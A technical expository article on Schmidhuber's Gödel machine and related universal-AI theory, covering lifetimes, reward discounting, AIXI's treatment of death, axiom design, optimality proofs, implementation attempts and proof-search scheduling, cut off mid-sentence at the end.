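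An agent that lives forever and keeps an exact clock therefore needs a growing memory, although the growth can be very slow. Counting every nanosecond since the Big Bang would take only 89 bits. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, Hutter suggests 2^(2¹⁶) cycles as an example of a lifespan that is very long but simple to describe. A clock for that lifespan would need 65,536 bits, or 8 kilobytes. The limit affects theorems about agents that live forever much more than any computer people could build.

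### Ten years spent on faster hardware

Schmidhuber suggests that a Gödel machine with a known lifetime of 100 years might prove that it should spend ten of them building faster hardware. He gives no figures for the gain. Suppose the machine receives no reward while it builds, and its yearly reward afterwards is proportional to its speed. If it receives 1 per year at its present speed, it collects 100 without the project and 90*k* with it, where *k* is the speed-up. The project increases total reward if *k* is greater than 100/90, or about 1.11.

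With *R* years left, the condition is *k* > *R*/(*R* − 10). With 20 years left, the machine's speed must more than double. With 12 years left, the machine has only two years to use the new hardware, so the speed-up must be greater than sixfold. With ten years left or fewer, no speed-up is large enough. A proof that the project is worthwhile is therefore valid only for part of the machine's life, and that part can end before a long proof search finishes.

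The assumption that reward is proportional to speed is optimistic. Steunebrink, Koutník and colleagues (2013), in *Resource-Bounded Machines are Motivated to be Effective, Efficient, and Curious*, point out that many motors have a top speed, which limits any routine that controls them. If a robot spends half its working time on computation and half on movement, even an infinitely fast processor only doubles its output. With 100 years left, the project is still worthwhile if it makes the processor more than 1.25 times as fast. With 12 years left, it can never be worthwhile, because the two years remaining after the project would yield at most four years' worth of output at the original rate, compared with twelve without the project.

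### A fixed horizon or discounted rewards

The horizon is the last cycle whose reward the agent considers. Hutter writes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that if the designer knows the agent's lifetime, planning to the end of it correctly maximises expected reward. If the lifetime is unknown, a tempting substitute is a horizon that moves with the agent, as in chess programs that look a fixed number of moves ahead.

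An agent with a moving horizon can change its plan without learning anything it could not have foreseen. Suppose it considers only the current cycle and the next. In cycle 1 it gives up a reward of 0.5 to get a tool that will let it collect 1 in cycle 2. In cycle 2 it also considers cycle 3, where it can collect 5 if it leaves the tool unused. It therefore leaves the tool unused and ends with 4.5, while an agent that had planned for all three cycles from the start would have skipped the tool and ended with 5. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) calls this time inconsistency and avoids it by fixing a finite lifetime.

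The usual alternative is geometric discounting, which multiplies a reward by a factor γ below 1 for every cycle of delay. Kaelbling and colleagues note that γ can be interpreted as "a probability of living another step". If the agent has a constant chance γ of surviving each cycle, its expected sum of rewards equals a discounted sum over an endless life. Geometric discounting is time consistent and keeps the sum finite.

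Discounting still requires choosing a time scale. Hutter defines the effective horizon as the number of cycles after which no more than half of the total weight remains. With γ = 0.95 this is 14 cycles. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a more general definition, under which 99 per cent of the weight falls within 90 cycles for the same γ. For any such horizon, there is a task that needs a longer one. Hutter's example is that five moves are enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

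If a designer discounts once per hardware cycle instead of once per round of perceiving and acting, γ must be extremely close to 1. At a billion cycles per second, an effective horizon of one year requires a γ of about 1 − 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁷. Standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds this to exactly 1, which removes the discount.

Hutter's general form of discounting weights each cycle by its number rather than by its distance from the present. This keeps the agent consistent for any weights with a finite sum. A fixed lifetime is a special case, with a weight of 1 up to *T* and 0 afterwards. Hutter recommends quadratic discounting, in which cycle *k* has a weight of about 1/*k*². The effective horizon then equals the agent's age, and the designer does not have to choose a time scale. He remarks that people of age *k* seldom plan for more than the next *k* years.

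These methods differ widely in how much faster the new hardware must be for the ten-year project to break even. The table shows the break-even speed-up for a machine whose actual lifetime is 100 years, with one round of discounting per year and quadratic weights of exactly 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)).

| Years left | Fixed lifetime | Geometric, γ = 0.95 | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.11 | 1.67 | 11 |
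| 50 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 1.20 |
| 12 | 6 | 1.67 | 1.11 |

Both discounting agents plan as if they would live forever. With 12 years left, the quadratic agent would accept a speed-up of 1.2 and collect 2.4 instead of 12. At the start of its life, it would refuse a tenfold speed-up and collect 100 instead of 900.

Quadratic discounting, which Hutter intends for agents without a known lifetime, does badly in this comparison. If its weights are read as chances of survival, the agent always has about a one in four chance of reaching twice its present age. Designers who have no better information about *T* might accept that assumption, but it does not fit a machine with a fixed limit.

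The choice of weights matters less for agents that live forever. Hutter proves that if the long-run average reward and the limit of the discounted value both exist, they are equal for any weights that never increase from one cycle to the next. The theorem concerns only the limit, so it gives no such guarantee for an agent that lives 100 years.

### Death as missing probability

AIXI's predictions contain something that looks like a chance of death, though nobody designed them to. AIXI combines the predictions of many programs. Some of these stop producing output, and the halting problem makes it impossible to identify them all in advance. The probabilities AIXI assigns to its possible next inputs can therefore add up to less than 1. An incomplete distribution like this is called a semimeasure.

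Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. If only two inputs are possible and the agent gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the missing 0.1 is its estimated chance of dying before the next input. Death here means that no further input arrives, so the agent never acts again, because it chooses each action in response to an input. Martin et al. prove that an agent that maximises reward behaves exactly as if death were a state it could never leave, with a reward of 0 in every later cycle.

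The zero reward after death matters because it stays fixed when a designer adds the same constant to all the other rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an environment with a safe action that gives a reward of 1 and a risky action that gives a reward of 2 but, half the time, ends the agent's life before the reward arrives. Rewards in successive cycles are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Always choosing the risky action is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so the agent should choose the safe one.

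If 3 is subtracted from both rewards, the safe policy is worth −2 and the risky policy −1/3, so the agent should take the risk because it is likely to die sooner. With complete probabilities, the same shift would lower the value of every policy by the same amount and leave their ranking unchanged. Martin and colleagues prove the extreme cases for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some other action has a value above zero, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can.

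Schmidhuber's utility has the same property when the agent can affect *T*. Subtracting a constant *c* from every reward lowers the utility by *c* times the expected number of remaining cycles. This reduction is the same for every option if *T* is fixed, but the petrol robot's two options differ in expected length. If the robot earns −1 an hour instead of 1, the trip to the depot is worth −13.7 and staying put is worth −5, so staying put becomes better than the trip, and driving off a cliff immediately is better than either. A designer can prevent the reversal by representing death explicitly and shifting its reward along with the others.

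Survival also distorts what AIXI learns about danger. Suppose an agent considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under the first, it has a 10 per cent chance of dying in every cycle, and under the second it is safe, but the inputs look the same. If the agent survives ten cycles, the probability it assigns to the dangerous hypothesis falls to 26 per cent, and after 50 it is about half a per cent, even if that hypothesis is true. This happens because the agent can never observe its own death, the only event that would count against its safety. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying tends to zero along the sequence of actions it takes. It may still expect other actions to kill it, since an agent that never goes near a cliff gets no evidence that cliffs are harmless.

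Researchers disagree about whether the missing probability represents death. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) interprets it as death, both for an agent that stops acting and for a world that ends. But Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. A program that stops predicting may just be a bad hypothesis. They find it equally natural to treat the missing 0.1 as total ignorance about how that probability is divided among the possible inputs. One method of calculating values under this interpretation gives the standard formula for discounted rewards as a special case, so the formula does not show which interpretation is correct. For a machine with a real risk of failure, it is safer to state the risk as an assumption about the environment than to rely on the missing probability, which is a by-product of the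 prediction method.

### Counting cycles or seconds

Schmidhuber's clock counts the hardware's own cycles. Ten years after the first Gödel machine paper, Steunebrink and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, rejected such clocks for agents in the real world. They insist that time is a resource from the external environment, which an agent must measure with an external clock. Processor speed then matters, and so do the constant-factor slowdowns that O() notation leaves out.

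The hardware project shows why it matters whether the lifetime is counted in cycles or in years. Suppose that *T* is 3.2 × 10¹⁸ cycles and that cycles on the old and new hardware count equally. After ten years of building, the machine has 90 per cent of its cycles left. If the new hardware is twice as fast, it uses them up in 45 years instead of 90. It does no more work than the old hardware could have done in those cycles, and the machine has used a tenth of its lifetime on building. Schmidhuber's example makes sense only because he states the lifetime in years. Within his formalism, one can treat the new hardware as part of the environment and let the original clock run at its old rate, which makes that clock external to the new hardware.

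Deadlines outside the machine raise the same problem. In another of Schmidhuber's examples, an agent with an empty fridge has half an hour before the shops close. At a billion cycles per second, that is 1.8 × 10¹² cycles. If the processor runs at half speed to save energy, the same number of cycles takes an hour, and by then the shops have closed. Steunebrink and colleagues point out that a machine can often finish sooner by using more energy, but that it can't meet some deadlines however much energy it uses.

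A cycle counter has an advantage over an external clock for an agent that reasons by proof, because the agent can work out from its program and the rules of its hardware exactly how many cycles a computation will take. An external clock is an input, and reading it takes time. A designer can combine the two by stating *T* in years and bounding the processor's speed. If the speed always lies between 0.9 and 1.1 billion cycles per second, a life of 100 years has between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 3.5 × 10¹⁸ cycles. A 62-bit clock can count either number, but a proof that relies on having enough cycles left must hold for the smaller one.

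## Describing the machine so that the agent can reason about it

A Gödel machine's proof searcher can use a fact about the hardware, the lifetime or the goal only if that fact is among its axioms or in its memory. The designer therefore has to write the choices described in the earlier sections as formulas. These build on the equation *s*(*t*) = *F*(*s*(*t* − 1), *Env*(*t* − 1)), in which Schmidhuber treats the hardware state *s* as a string of bits. The string contains the clock, the inputs, the outputs and the software *p*, which initially consists of the solver, the proof searcher and the axioms. A rewrite can replace all of *p*, including the axioms, but not the clock or the inputs, which only the hardware can change.

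A formula refers to a piece of memory by its bit positions and the cycle. For example, *s*₇:₉(1) = 010 means that bits 7 to 9 were 010 in cycle 1.

### Six groups of axioms

| Group | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How the state, apart from inputs, changes from one cycle to the next | The instruction pointer rises by 1 |
| Reward | The costs of instructions and outputs, and the value of inputs | The input 11 in bits 17 and 18 adds 3 to the total reward |
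| Environment | How the world may react to outputs | The world is a program drawn from the Speed Prior |
| Uncertainty and strings | Arithmetic, probability and the handling of bit strings | The textbook axioms of probability |
| Initial state | The contents of memory in cycle 1 | Bits 7 to 9 were 010 |
| Utility | The quantity to maximise | The expected sum of rewards until *T* |

On a deterministic machine, the hardware and initial state axioms determine everything that happens until the first input arrives. After that, the agent also needs the environment axioms. Schmidhuber's options range from very weak assumptions, such as that the world follows some computable probability distribution, to a complete description of how the world will behave. Stronger assumptions let the agent prove more, but they are more likely to be false.

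The reward example in the table is incomplete because it specifies how the total changes only when the two bits are 11. Unless the designer adds axioms for 00, 01 and 10, the agent cannot prove an upper limit on the reward any program will earn, and it needs such limits to show that one program is better than another.

### A proof about two steps

A machine with three binary cells is small enough to describe completely. Let *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ be the cells, *h* the position of the head and *q* the internal state, which is either "carry" or "halted". The machine follows the rules of the binary counter, except that it halts if the carry reaches the left end of the tape. Its hardware axioms apply to every cycle *t* with 1 ≤ *t* < *T*:

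- Carry: if *q*(*t*) = carry, *h*(*t*) = *i*, *c*ᵢ(*t*) = 1 and *i* > 1, then *c*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = 0, *h*(*t* + 1) = *i* − 1 and *q*(*t* + 1) = carry.
- Finish: if *q*(*t*) = carry, *h*(*t*) = *i* and *c*ᵢ(*t*) = 0, then *c*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = 1, *h*(*t* + 1) = *i* and *q*(*t* + 1) = halted.
- Left end: if *q*(*t*) = carry, *h*(*t*) = 1 and *c*₁(*t*) = 1, then *c*₁(*t* + 1) = 0, *h*(*t* + 1) = 1 and *q*(*t* + 1) = halted.
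- Rest: if *q*(*t*) = halted, then all cells, *h* and *q* are the same at *t* + 1.
- Other cells: if *h*(*t*) = *i* and *j* ≠ *i*, then *c*ⱼ(*t* + 1) = *c*ⱼ(*t*).

In cycle 1 the cells hold 101 (five in binary), the head is on cell 3, and the state is "carry". The lifetime *T* is 10. The following proof shows that in cycle 3 the cells hold 110 (six) and the machine has halted.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
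|---|---|---|
| 1 | *c*₁(1) = 1, *c*₂(1) = 0, *c*₃(1) = 1, *h*(1) = 3, *q*(1) = carry | Initial state |
| 2 | *c*₃(2) = 0, *h*(2) = 2, *q*(2) = carry | Carry, with *t* = 1 and *i* = 3 |
| 3 | *c*₁(2) = 1, *c*₂(2) = 0 | Other cells, with *t* = 1 |
| 4 | *c*₂(3) = 1, *h*(3) = 2, *q*(3) = halted | Finish, with *t* = 2 and *i* = 2 |
| 5 | *c*₁(3) = 1, *c*₃(3) = 0 | Other cells, with *t* = 2 |

Line 3 needs an axiom, even though it looks obvious. The Carry axiom covers only the cell under the head, so without the axiom for the other cells, *c*₂ could have any value in cycle 2 and line 4 would not follow. The proof also depends on the lifetime, because if *T* were 2, the axioms would not apply at *t* = 2 and the agent could prove nothing about cycle 3.

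A proof like this grows with every step it covers, so for a long computation it takes more work than running the machine. The agent needs general theorems instead, such as the theorem that a binary counter takes *k* + 1 steps to carry through *k* ones. One proof by induction covers every *k*.

### An axiom for a real processor

Schmidhuber also gives an axiom for a processor with a 64-bit instruction pointer, stored in the first 64 bits of the state:

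∀*t* ∀*n*: (0 < *n* < 2⁶⁴ − 1) ∧ (1 < *t* < *T*) ∧ (*num*(*s*₁:₆₄(*t*)) = *n*) ∧ (*s*₆₅(*t*) = 0) → *num*(*s*₁:₆₄(*t* + 1)) = *n* + 1

Here ∀ means "for all", ∧ means "and", → means "implies", and *num* turns a string of bits into the number it encodes. In words, if the pointer holds *n* and bit 65 does not signal a jump to another address, the pointer holds *n* + 1 in the next cycle.

The condition *n* < 2⁶⁴ − 1 prevents a contradiction at overflow. The largest number that 64 bits can encode is 2⁶⁴ − 1. Without the condition, the axiom would require a pointer at that value to hold 2⁶⁴ next, but the arithmetic axioms imply that no 64-bit string encodes 2⁶⁴. The agent would have a contradiction as soon as it found the pointer at its maximum. With the condition, the axiom does not cover that case, so the designer has to add another one, for instance that the pointer returns to 0.

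The axiom requires *t* < *T* because its conclusion concerns cycle *t* + 1, and the machine has no state after its last cycle, *T*. An agent that does not know *T* can still use the axiom, but it must first show that *t* < *T*, or how likely this is. Schmidhuber's axioms are meant to allow proofs of bounds on the expected remaining lifetime.

The example also leaves out cycle 1 and address 0. If a designer copied it unchanged, the agent could not work out where its pointer goes after the first instruction.

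### A program that contains its own description

The axioms describe the initial program *p*(1) and are also part of it. This is possible because, as Schmidhuber notes, software may include a program that can print the software, so *p*(1) can contain a method for reconstructing its text instead of the text itself. If *p*(1) contained a literal copy of itself along with anything else, it would have to be longer than itself.

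Suppose the code is a string *B* of 1,000 bits, and the designer stores a second copy of *B* directly after it as data. The whole program is then *BB*, which is 2,000 bits long. A routine in *B* prints the data twice, which outputs the whole program. The data only has to describe the code, because printing it a second time reproduces the data as well. *B* can also contain the solver, the proof searcher and the description of the hardware, which is a finite text.

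This method doubles the size of the program, which can be a problem on a space-bounded machine. A machine that can read its own memory may avoid the second copy by reading its initial contents in place, if it has not overwritten them.

### Building proofs with limited memory

The proof searcher runs small programs that Schmidhuber calls proof techniques, and the order in which it tries them is part of how the agent divides its time. Proof techniques can change the current proof only through six instructions. *get-axiom(n)* adds the *n*-th axiom to the proof. *apply-rule(k, m, n)* applies the *k*-th rule of inference to lines *m* and *n*, and stops the proof technique if the rule does not fit. Every line therefore follows from the axioms and recorded observations, so the finished proof needs no further checking. *set-switchprog* selects *switchprog*, the candidate program that would carry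 out the rewrite.

*delete-theorem(m)* removes a line from the proof to free storage. In the three-cell example, lines 2 and 3 contain the whole configuration in cycle 2, so the searcher can delete line 1 once it has them. If it continues this way, a proof that covers a thousand steps needs room for only about two configurations at a time. But no later step can use a deleted line, so the searcher may have to prove the same fact again, which takes more cycles. *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners* (Schmidhuber, 2005) describes an earlier version of the design that has only five instructions and no way to delete a line.

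*state2theorem(m, n)* reads bits *m* to *n* of the state and adds their contents to the proof as a time-stamped theorem. The agent can use this to reason about inputs from the environment, which usually do not follow from the axioms and so have to be observed. It can also run a program and read the result, which is sometimes the fastest way to find out what the program computes.

In Schmidhuber's example, the agent calls the instruction for bits 6 to 9 in cycle 7,770,000 and gets the theorem *s*₆:₉(7775555) = 1001. The time in the theorem is 5,555 cycles after the call because the instruction first has to check that the bits are safe to read and then read the clock, which changes in the meantime.

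Some parts of memory change because the agent reads them. The instruction pointer moves with every instruction, including those that read it, so a value copied bit by bit could mix parts of several different addresses. *state2theorem* therefore first checks whether the rest of its own code might alter the bits to be copied. If it might, *state2theorem* adds nothing to the proof.

Schmidhuber suggests two ways around this. The hardware can save a copy of its fast-changing variables every *c* cycles, so the agent can read recent values. The agent can also sometimes work out the pointer's position by analysing the running code. Neither method works for every variable. Schmidhuber compares the remaining limit to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, because in both cases measuring something disturbs it.

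### The target theorem and its deadline

The last instruction, *check()*, tests whether the final line of the proof is a target theorem:

*u*(*s*(*t*₁) ⊕ (*switchbit*(*t*₁) = 1), *Env*(*t*₁)) > *u*(*s*(*t*₁) ⊕ (*switchbit*(*t*₁) = 0), *Env*(*t*₁))

The variable *switchbit* is a single bit of memory. If it is 1 at time *t*₁, the machine runs *switchprog*. If it is 0, the machine continues with *p*, including its search for other rewrites. The symbol ⊕ means that the rest of the state stays the same. The theorem is that from *t*₁ onwards, running *switchprog* has a higher utility than continuing with *p*.

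The agent can prove this without calculating either utility. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. It may be easy to show that this is worth the few cycles the rewrite takes, whatever the exact gain. He also offers a relaxed version that replaces > with ≥, so the machine switches as soon as it can prove that the change will not make things worse.

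The theorem has to refer to a future cycle because checking and switching take time. Suppose the searcher completes a proof in cycle 1,000,000, *t*₁ is 1,200,000, and *check()* needs 50,000 cycles before it can set the bit. It sets *switchbit* to 1 in cycle 1,050,000, waits until *t*₁ has passed and then starts *switchprog*. If *t*₁ had been 1,040,000, *check()* would have found that too little time was left and stopped without setting the bit. The searcher would then need a new proof with a later *t*₁, even if the rewrite was still a good idea. The proof technique therefore has to choose a *t*₁ that leaves enough time to finish and check the proof without delaying the improvement more than necessary.

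### The Global Optimality Theorem

Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem addresses the worry that a machine accepting any provable improvement could make a small improvement now that prevents a larger one later. It applies to any utility function that one can state formally, provided that the axioms are consistent. If the machine executes *switchprog* after proving the target theorem, then starting *switchprog* has a higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce an alternative.

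The proof compares the machine's two options at *t*₁, which are to run *switchprog* or to continue with *p*. Continuing with *p* includes continuing the search, so the utility of that option already reflects every rewrite that the search would find later. If waiting for a later rewrite were better, the target theorem would be false, and Schmidhuber concludes that the searcher could not have proved it.

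Suppose 1,000 cycles remain after *t*₁. The present program earns 1 every ten cycles, so it would earn 100 in that time. Program A earns 1 every five cycles, but installing it takes 100 cycles, during which the machine earns nothing. It would earn 180 in the remaining 900 cycles, so the machine should switch if the search will find nothing else.

Now suppose that the present searcher would need only 200 more cycles to find program B, which also takes 100 cycles to install and then earns 1 every two cycles. If the machine waits for B, it collects 20 during the search and 350 after installing B, for a total of 370. If it installs A first and A continues the same search, it collects 40 before finding B and 300 after installing it, for a total of 340. The target theorem for A is therefore false, even though A is better than the present program. Even if no such B exists, the searcher must show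 that its own future search will not find one in time before it can prove the theorem, and it may be unable to do so.

The theorem does not show that the machine installs the best possible program. A program that earns 1 in every cycle has no effect on the comparison if the searcher would never find it, so a weak searcher makes it easier for a mediocre rewrite to be "globally optimal". The theorem also does not show that the machine will ever find a rewrite. It applies equally to a machine that never completes a proof and runs its first program until *T*.

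Consistency is also weaker than what the proof requires. Axioms can be free of contradictions and still be false of the actual machine, and then the searcher may prove a false target theorem. To rule this out, the axioms have to be true, or at least imply no false target theorems.

### When the description is wrong

The 2005 paper contains a small example of a false description. According to its text, the instruction pointer rises by 64 each time, but the formula below adds 1. If 64 is correct, the machine goes from address 640 to 704, but the axiom implies that it goes to 641. The slip is unlikely to mislead a reader, and the 2006 text no longer mentions 64. But a proof searcher using this axiom would draw false conclusions about almost every program.

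Errors in the cycle counts are harder to notice. Suppose that installing program A in the example above takes 600 cycles, but the axioms give the figure as 100. A then earns 80 instead of 180, less than the 100 the old program would have earned. The searcher's proof is valid and its axioms are consistent, but the rewrite makes the agent worse off.

The hardware can also fail. If a fault changes a cell from 0 to 1, *state2theorem* may record a 1 where the axioms imply a 0. The agent can then use this contradiction to prove any target theorem.

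Schmidhuber suggests treating the hardware as probabilistic, and writes that this may be the most realistic approach because all physical hardware makes errors. The expected value in the utility function then averages over the possible behaviors of both the hardware and the environment. An unexpected observation need not contradict the axioms, because they only assign it a low probability.

In the three-cell example, suppose that each step follows the axioms with probability 0.999, independently of the others. Both steps then follow the axioms with probability 0.998. Over a thousand steps, the probability falls to 37 per cent. Over a lifetime of 3.2 × 10¹⁸ cycles, a 99 per cent chance of no error would require an error rate below about 3 × 10⁻²¹ per cycle.

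But a rewrite can be worthwhile without such reliability. If program A has a 1 per cent chance of failing during installation and earning nothing, its expected reward falls only from 180 to 178.2, which is well above 100. The designer must get the error rates roughly right, and a probabilistic axiom can also be false.

Proofs are also less certain, because the searcher runs on the same unreliable hardware. Schmidhuber notes that each theorem is then at best true with some probability and that the method for verifying proofs has to allow for this, but he does not work out such a method.

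### Attempts to build a Gödel machine

Schmidhuber left many details of the design open. *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2011) describes three difficulties that he and Bas Steunebrink found in the original specification when they tried to implement it. A sum of rewards over future time steps is awkward to program. The target theorem does not include *switchprog*, so its connection with *switchbit* is only implicit. It is also unclear how the state should encode the environment, its probabilities, the lifetime and the rewards.

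Their solution uses continuations, which are records of what a program will do next, such as "run A, then run C if B is true and D if it is false". The utility of a state *s* with a continuation *c* is the expected reward in *s* plus the expected utility of the state and continuation that follow the next instruction. The calculation ends when nothing is left to execute, so the formula no longer contains *T*. A designer who wants a fixed lifetime has to build it into the model of what can happen next.

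The new target theorem compares two continuations for the same future state:

*u*(*s*, {wait until *t*; run *switchprog*}) > *u*(*s*, {run the scheduler})

The scheduler alternates between the solver and the proof searcher, so running it means continuing as before. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber point out that the machine must calculate both sides with its present utility function. If it used the one stored in the state it is evaluating, it could justify a rewrite by changing its goal to one that gives the rewrite a high score.

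In 2011, the researchers developing the Gödel machine had not completed one. They had been building a virtual machine, a simulated computer, for a programming language whose programs can inspect and modify themselves. They wanted to eventually write the Gödel machine in assembly language, the instructions of a real processor. This would make self-inspection easy, but someone would first have to write axioms for the processor's whole instruction set.

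They continued this work in the chapter "Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation", in *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang and Goertzel, 2012). Among other topics, the chapter covers nested interpreters written in the language they interpret. Their 2011 paper had described this technique as simpler than a special virtual machine but inefficient.

By October 2013 Steunebrink had a working system for self-inspection called Sleight, which he described to Luke Muehlhauser in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. A program running on Sleight can read and change its own code, its variables and its list of unfinished calls. On an ordinary desktop computer, it has an opportunity to do so about every 20 nanoseconds. By default, Sleight pauses a process while another inspects it, so that values don't change during reading. A process can also inspect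 itself while it runs.

Steunebrink considered the technical problem of inspection at any time solved, but the Gödel machine was unfinished. He was still working on encoding Sleight's operational semantics, the exact rules for how each instruction changes the state, in a program that runs on Sleight. These rules correspond to the hardware axioms, a basic part of what a proof searcher needs. He also mentioned possible theoretical obstacles, including Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own proofs.

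No one appears to have reported a finished Gödel machine since then. In 2022 Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel presented Holon, which also reasons about itself and has a reference implementation, but it is a separate design. It combines symbolic and numerical inference using category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together.

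## Dividing the lifetime between search and action

A Gödel machine must divide its cycles between its solver and its proof searcher. The searcher must divide its share among the proof techniques, the small programs that build proofs. The searcher cannot determine in advance which techniques will reach a target theorem and which will run forever. Schmidhuber's design adapts a schedule that Leonid Levin published in 1973 for a simpler kind of problem.

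### Universal search

Levin's method is for problems whose answers are quick to check. Factoring a number into primes is an example, because multiplying the factors together should give back the number. The search runs every possible program, checks each one's output and stops at the first correct answer. It has to interleave the programs, because if it ran them one after another, the first that never halted would take up all the remaining time.

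Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a simple way, due to Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, to divide computing time among candidate programs. The first program gets every second step, the second gets every second remaining step, and so on, in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. Program *k* therefore gets one step in 2ᵏ. Suppose the program that solves the problem needs 1,000 steps. At a billion steps per second, the search takes about one second if this is program 20, but about 37,000 years if it is program 60.

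Levin's own version gives a program of *l* bits a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the time. If that program finds a solution, the search takes at most 2ˡ times as long as running it and checking its answer.

### A schedule for proof techniques

Schmidhuber applies the idea to proofs under the name Bias-Optimal Proof Search, or BIOPS. Before the search begins, the designer gives each proof technique *w* a probability *P*(*w*) that expresses how promising it looks. For example, if techniques are built from a set of 16 instructions, each instruction can contribute a factor of 1/16, so a technique with ten instructions has probability 2⁻⁴⁰.

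The search proceeds in phases. In phase *i*, the searcher takes every technique with a probability of at least 2⁻ⁱ and runs it for up to 2ⁱ · *P*(*w*) steps. It then undoes whatever the technique wrote in its working memory and moves on to the next. With only three techniques, the numbers of steps are:

| Phase | A, *P* = 1/2 | B, *P* = 1/4 | C, *P* = 1/8 | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | 1 |
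| 2 | 2 | 1 | – | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 53 |

If only C leads to a proof and it needs three steps, C succeeds in phase 5. Restarting C from the beginning in each phase wastes little time, because every phase is about as long as all the earlier ones together.

The techniques' probabilities add up to at most 1, so phase *i* takes at most 2ⁱ steps, and the first *i* phases together take fewer than 2ⁱ⁺¹. A technique that has a probability of 2⁻²⁰ and needs 10⁶ steps gets 524,288 steps in phase 39, which is too few. In phase 40 it gets 1,048,576 and finishes. The search has then taken at most 2⁴¹ steps, or 37 minutes at a billion steps per second. If the technique's probability is 2⁻⁶⁰, it finishes in phase 80, and the bound is 2⁸¹ steps, or 77 million years.

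Undoing a technique's changes takes about as long as running it, so these times could double. These times also rest on the assumption that no complete technique is the beginning of another, which keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) counts the steps of a similar search that tries every string of up to *i* bits in phase *i*, so each phase takes *i* · 2ⁱ steps. By that count, 40 phases take about 24 hours and 80 phases take six billion years.

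The name BIOPS refers to a property called bias-optimality. A search is *n*-bias-optimal if, for any total search time, it finds every solution *p* that takes no more than

*P*(*p*) · (total search time) / *n*

steps to create and test. It is simply bias-optimal if *n* = 1. For BIOPS, the phase lengths above give *n* = 4, not counting the undoing. In a search of 2⁴² steps, BIOPS is thus certain to find a solution that has a probability of 2⁻²⁰ and takes up to 2²⁰ steps, whereas a bias-optimal search would also find one that takes 2²² steps.

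This guarantee applies to any finite search time and contains no unknown constant, but it depends on the designer's choice of *P*. If the only useful technique has a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰, a search can be bias-optimal and still take millions of years to find it.

### What a hundred years of search can reach

A life of 100 years has 3.2 × 10¹⁸ cycles. If the searcher had all of them, it would complete phase 60 after at most 73 years. Phase 61 could take another 73, so the machine might not live to complete it. A technique is therefore certain to finish only if its number of steps divided by its probability is at most 2⁶⁰. The slower the technique, the shorter its program has to be:

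| Running time of the technique | Lowest probability | Instructions from a set of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond (10⁶ steps) | 2⁻⁴⁰ | 10 |
| 1 second | 2⁻³⁰ | 7 |
| 1 hour | 2⁻¹⁸ | 4 |
| 1 day | 2⁻¹³ | 3 |

Ten instructions are not many, although a short technique with a loop can produce a long proof. The designer can also supply more powerful instructions, such as one that runs a theorem prover. But the designer has to know which instructions will be useful, and each added instruction makes all the others less probable.

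The solver also needs cycles, but halving the searcher's share sets the search back by only one phase, because each phase is twice as long as the one before. With 1 per cent of all cycles, the searcher still completes phase 53, so it loses seven phases, or less than two instructions of program length. A small share therefore lets the search get almost as far by the end of the lifetime as a large one would, but every discovery comes later.

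Suppose a machine earns 1 per year when its solver has all the cycles, and proportionally less when it has fewer. There may be a rewrite that the searcher would find in one year if it had all the cycles. After this rewrite, the machine stops searching and earns 2 per year.

| Searcher's share | Year of the rewrite | Total reward if the rewrite exists | Total reward if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
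| 50% | 2 | 197 | 50 |
| 10% | 10 | 189 | 90 |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 99 |

Giving search a 10 per cent share is better than giving it 50 per cent unless the probability that the rewrite exists is greater than five in six. The designer has to choose the initial share without knowing that probability. Schmidhuber notes that one of the simplest rewrites would be to change the share, but the machine has to find the proof for that rewrite while still using the old share.

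BIOPS has another weakness when the agent's inputs keep changing. The guarantee for a technique assumes that it works whenever the searcher starts it, but each technique runs only once per phase, and phase 60 can last 37 years. Schmidhuber's agent with the empty fridge has half an hour before the shops close. Even a very short technique that would prove the agent should leave now might not run again for decades. A designer could give half of the searcher's cycles to a second search that restarts at phase 1 every ten minutes. The second search would complete phase 37 each time, and the main search would fall one phase behind.

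### Hutter's search for the fastest program

Levin's factor of 2ˡ multiplies the time for every problem the search solves. Hutter found a way to replace most of it with a cost that does not grow with the problem. His method, which Schmidhuber calls HSEARCH, starts with a program that may be slow, or with a formal specification of the problem. It then runs three processes side by side:

- The first gets 10 per cent of the time and goes through all possible proofs in order of length. It collects programs that provably give the same answers as the original, together with provable upper bounds on their running times.
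- The second also gets 10 per cent and calculates what these bounds are for the current input.
- The third gets 80 per cent and runs the program with the lowest bound so far. It keeps stopping and starting again with twice as many steps, which lets it change to a faster program when one turns up.

For any program *p* that the first process can find, with a provable time bound *t*ₚ(*x*) on input *x*, the whole method takes at most

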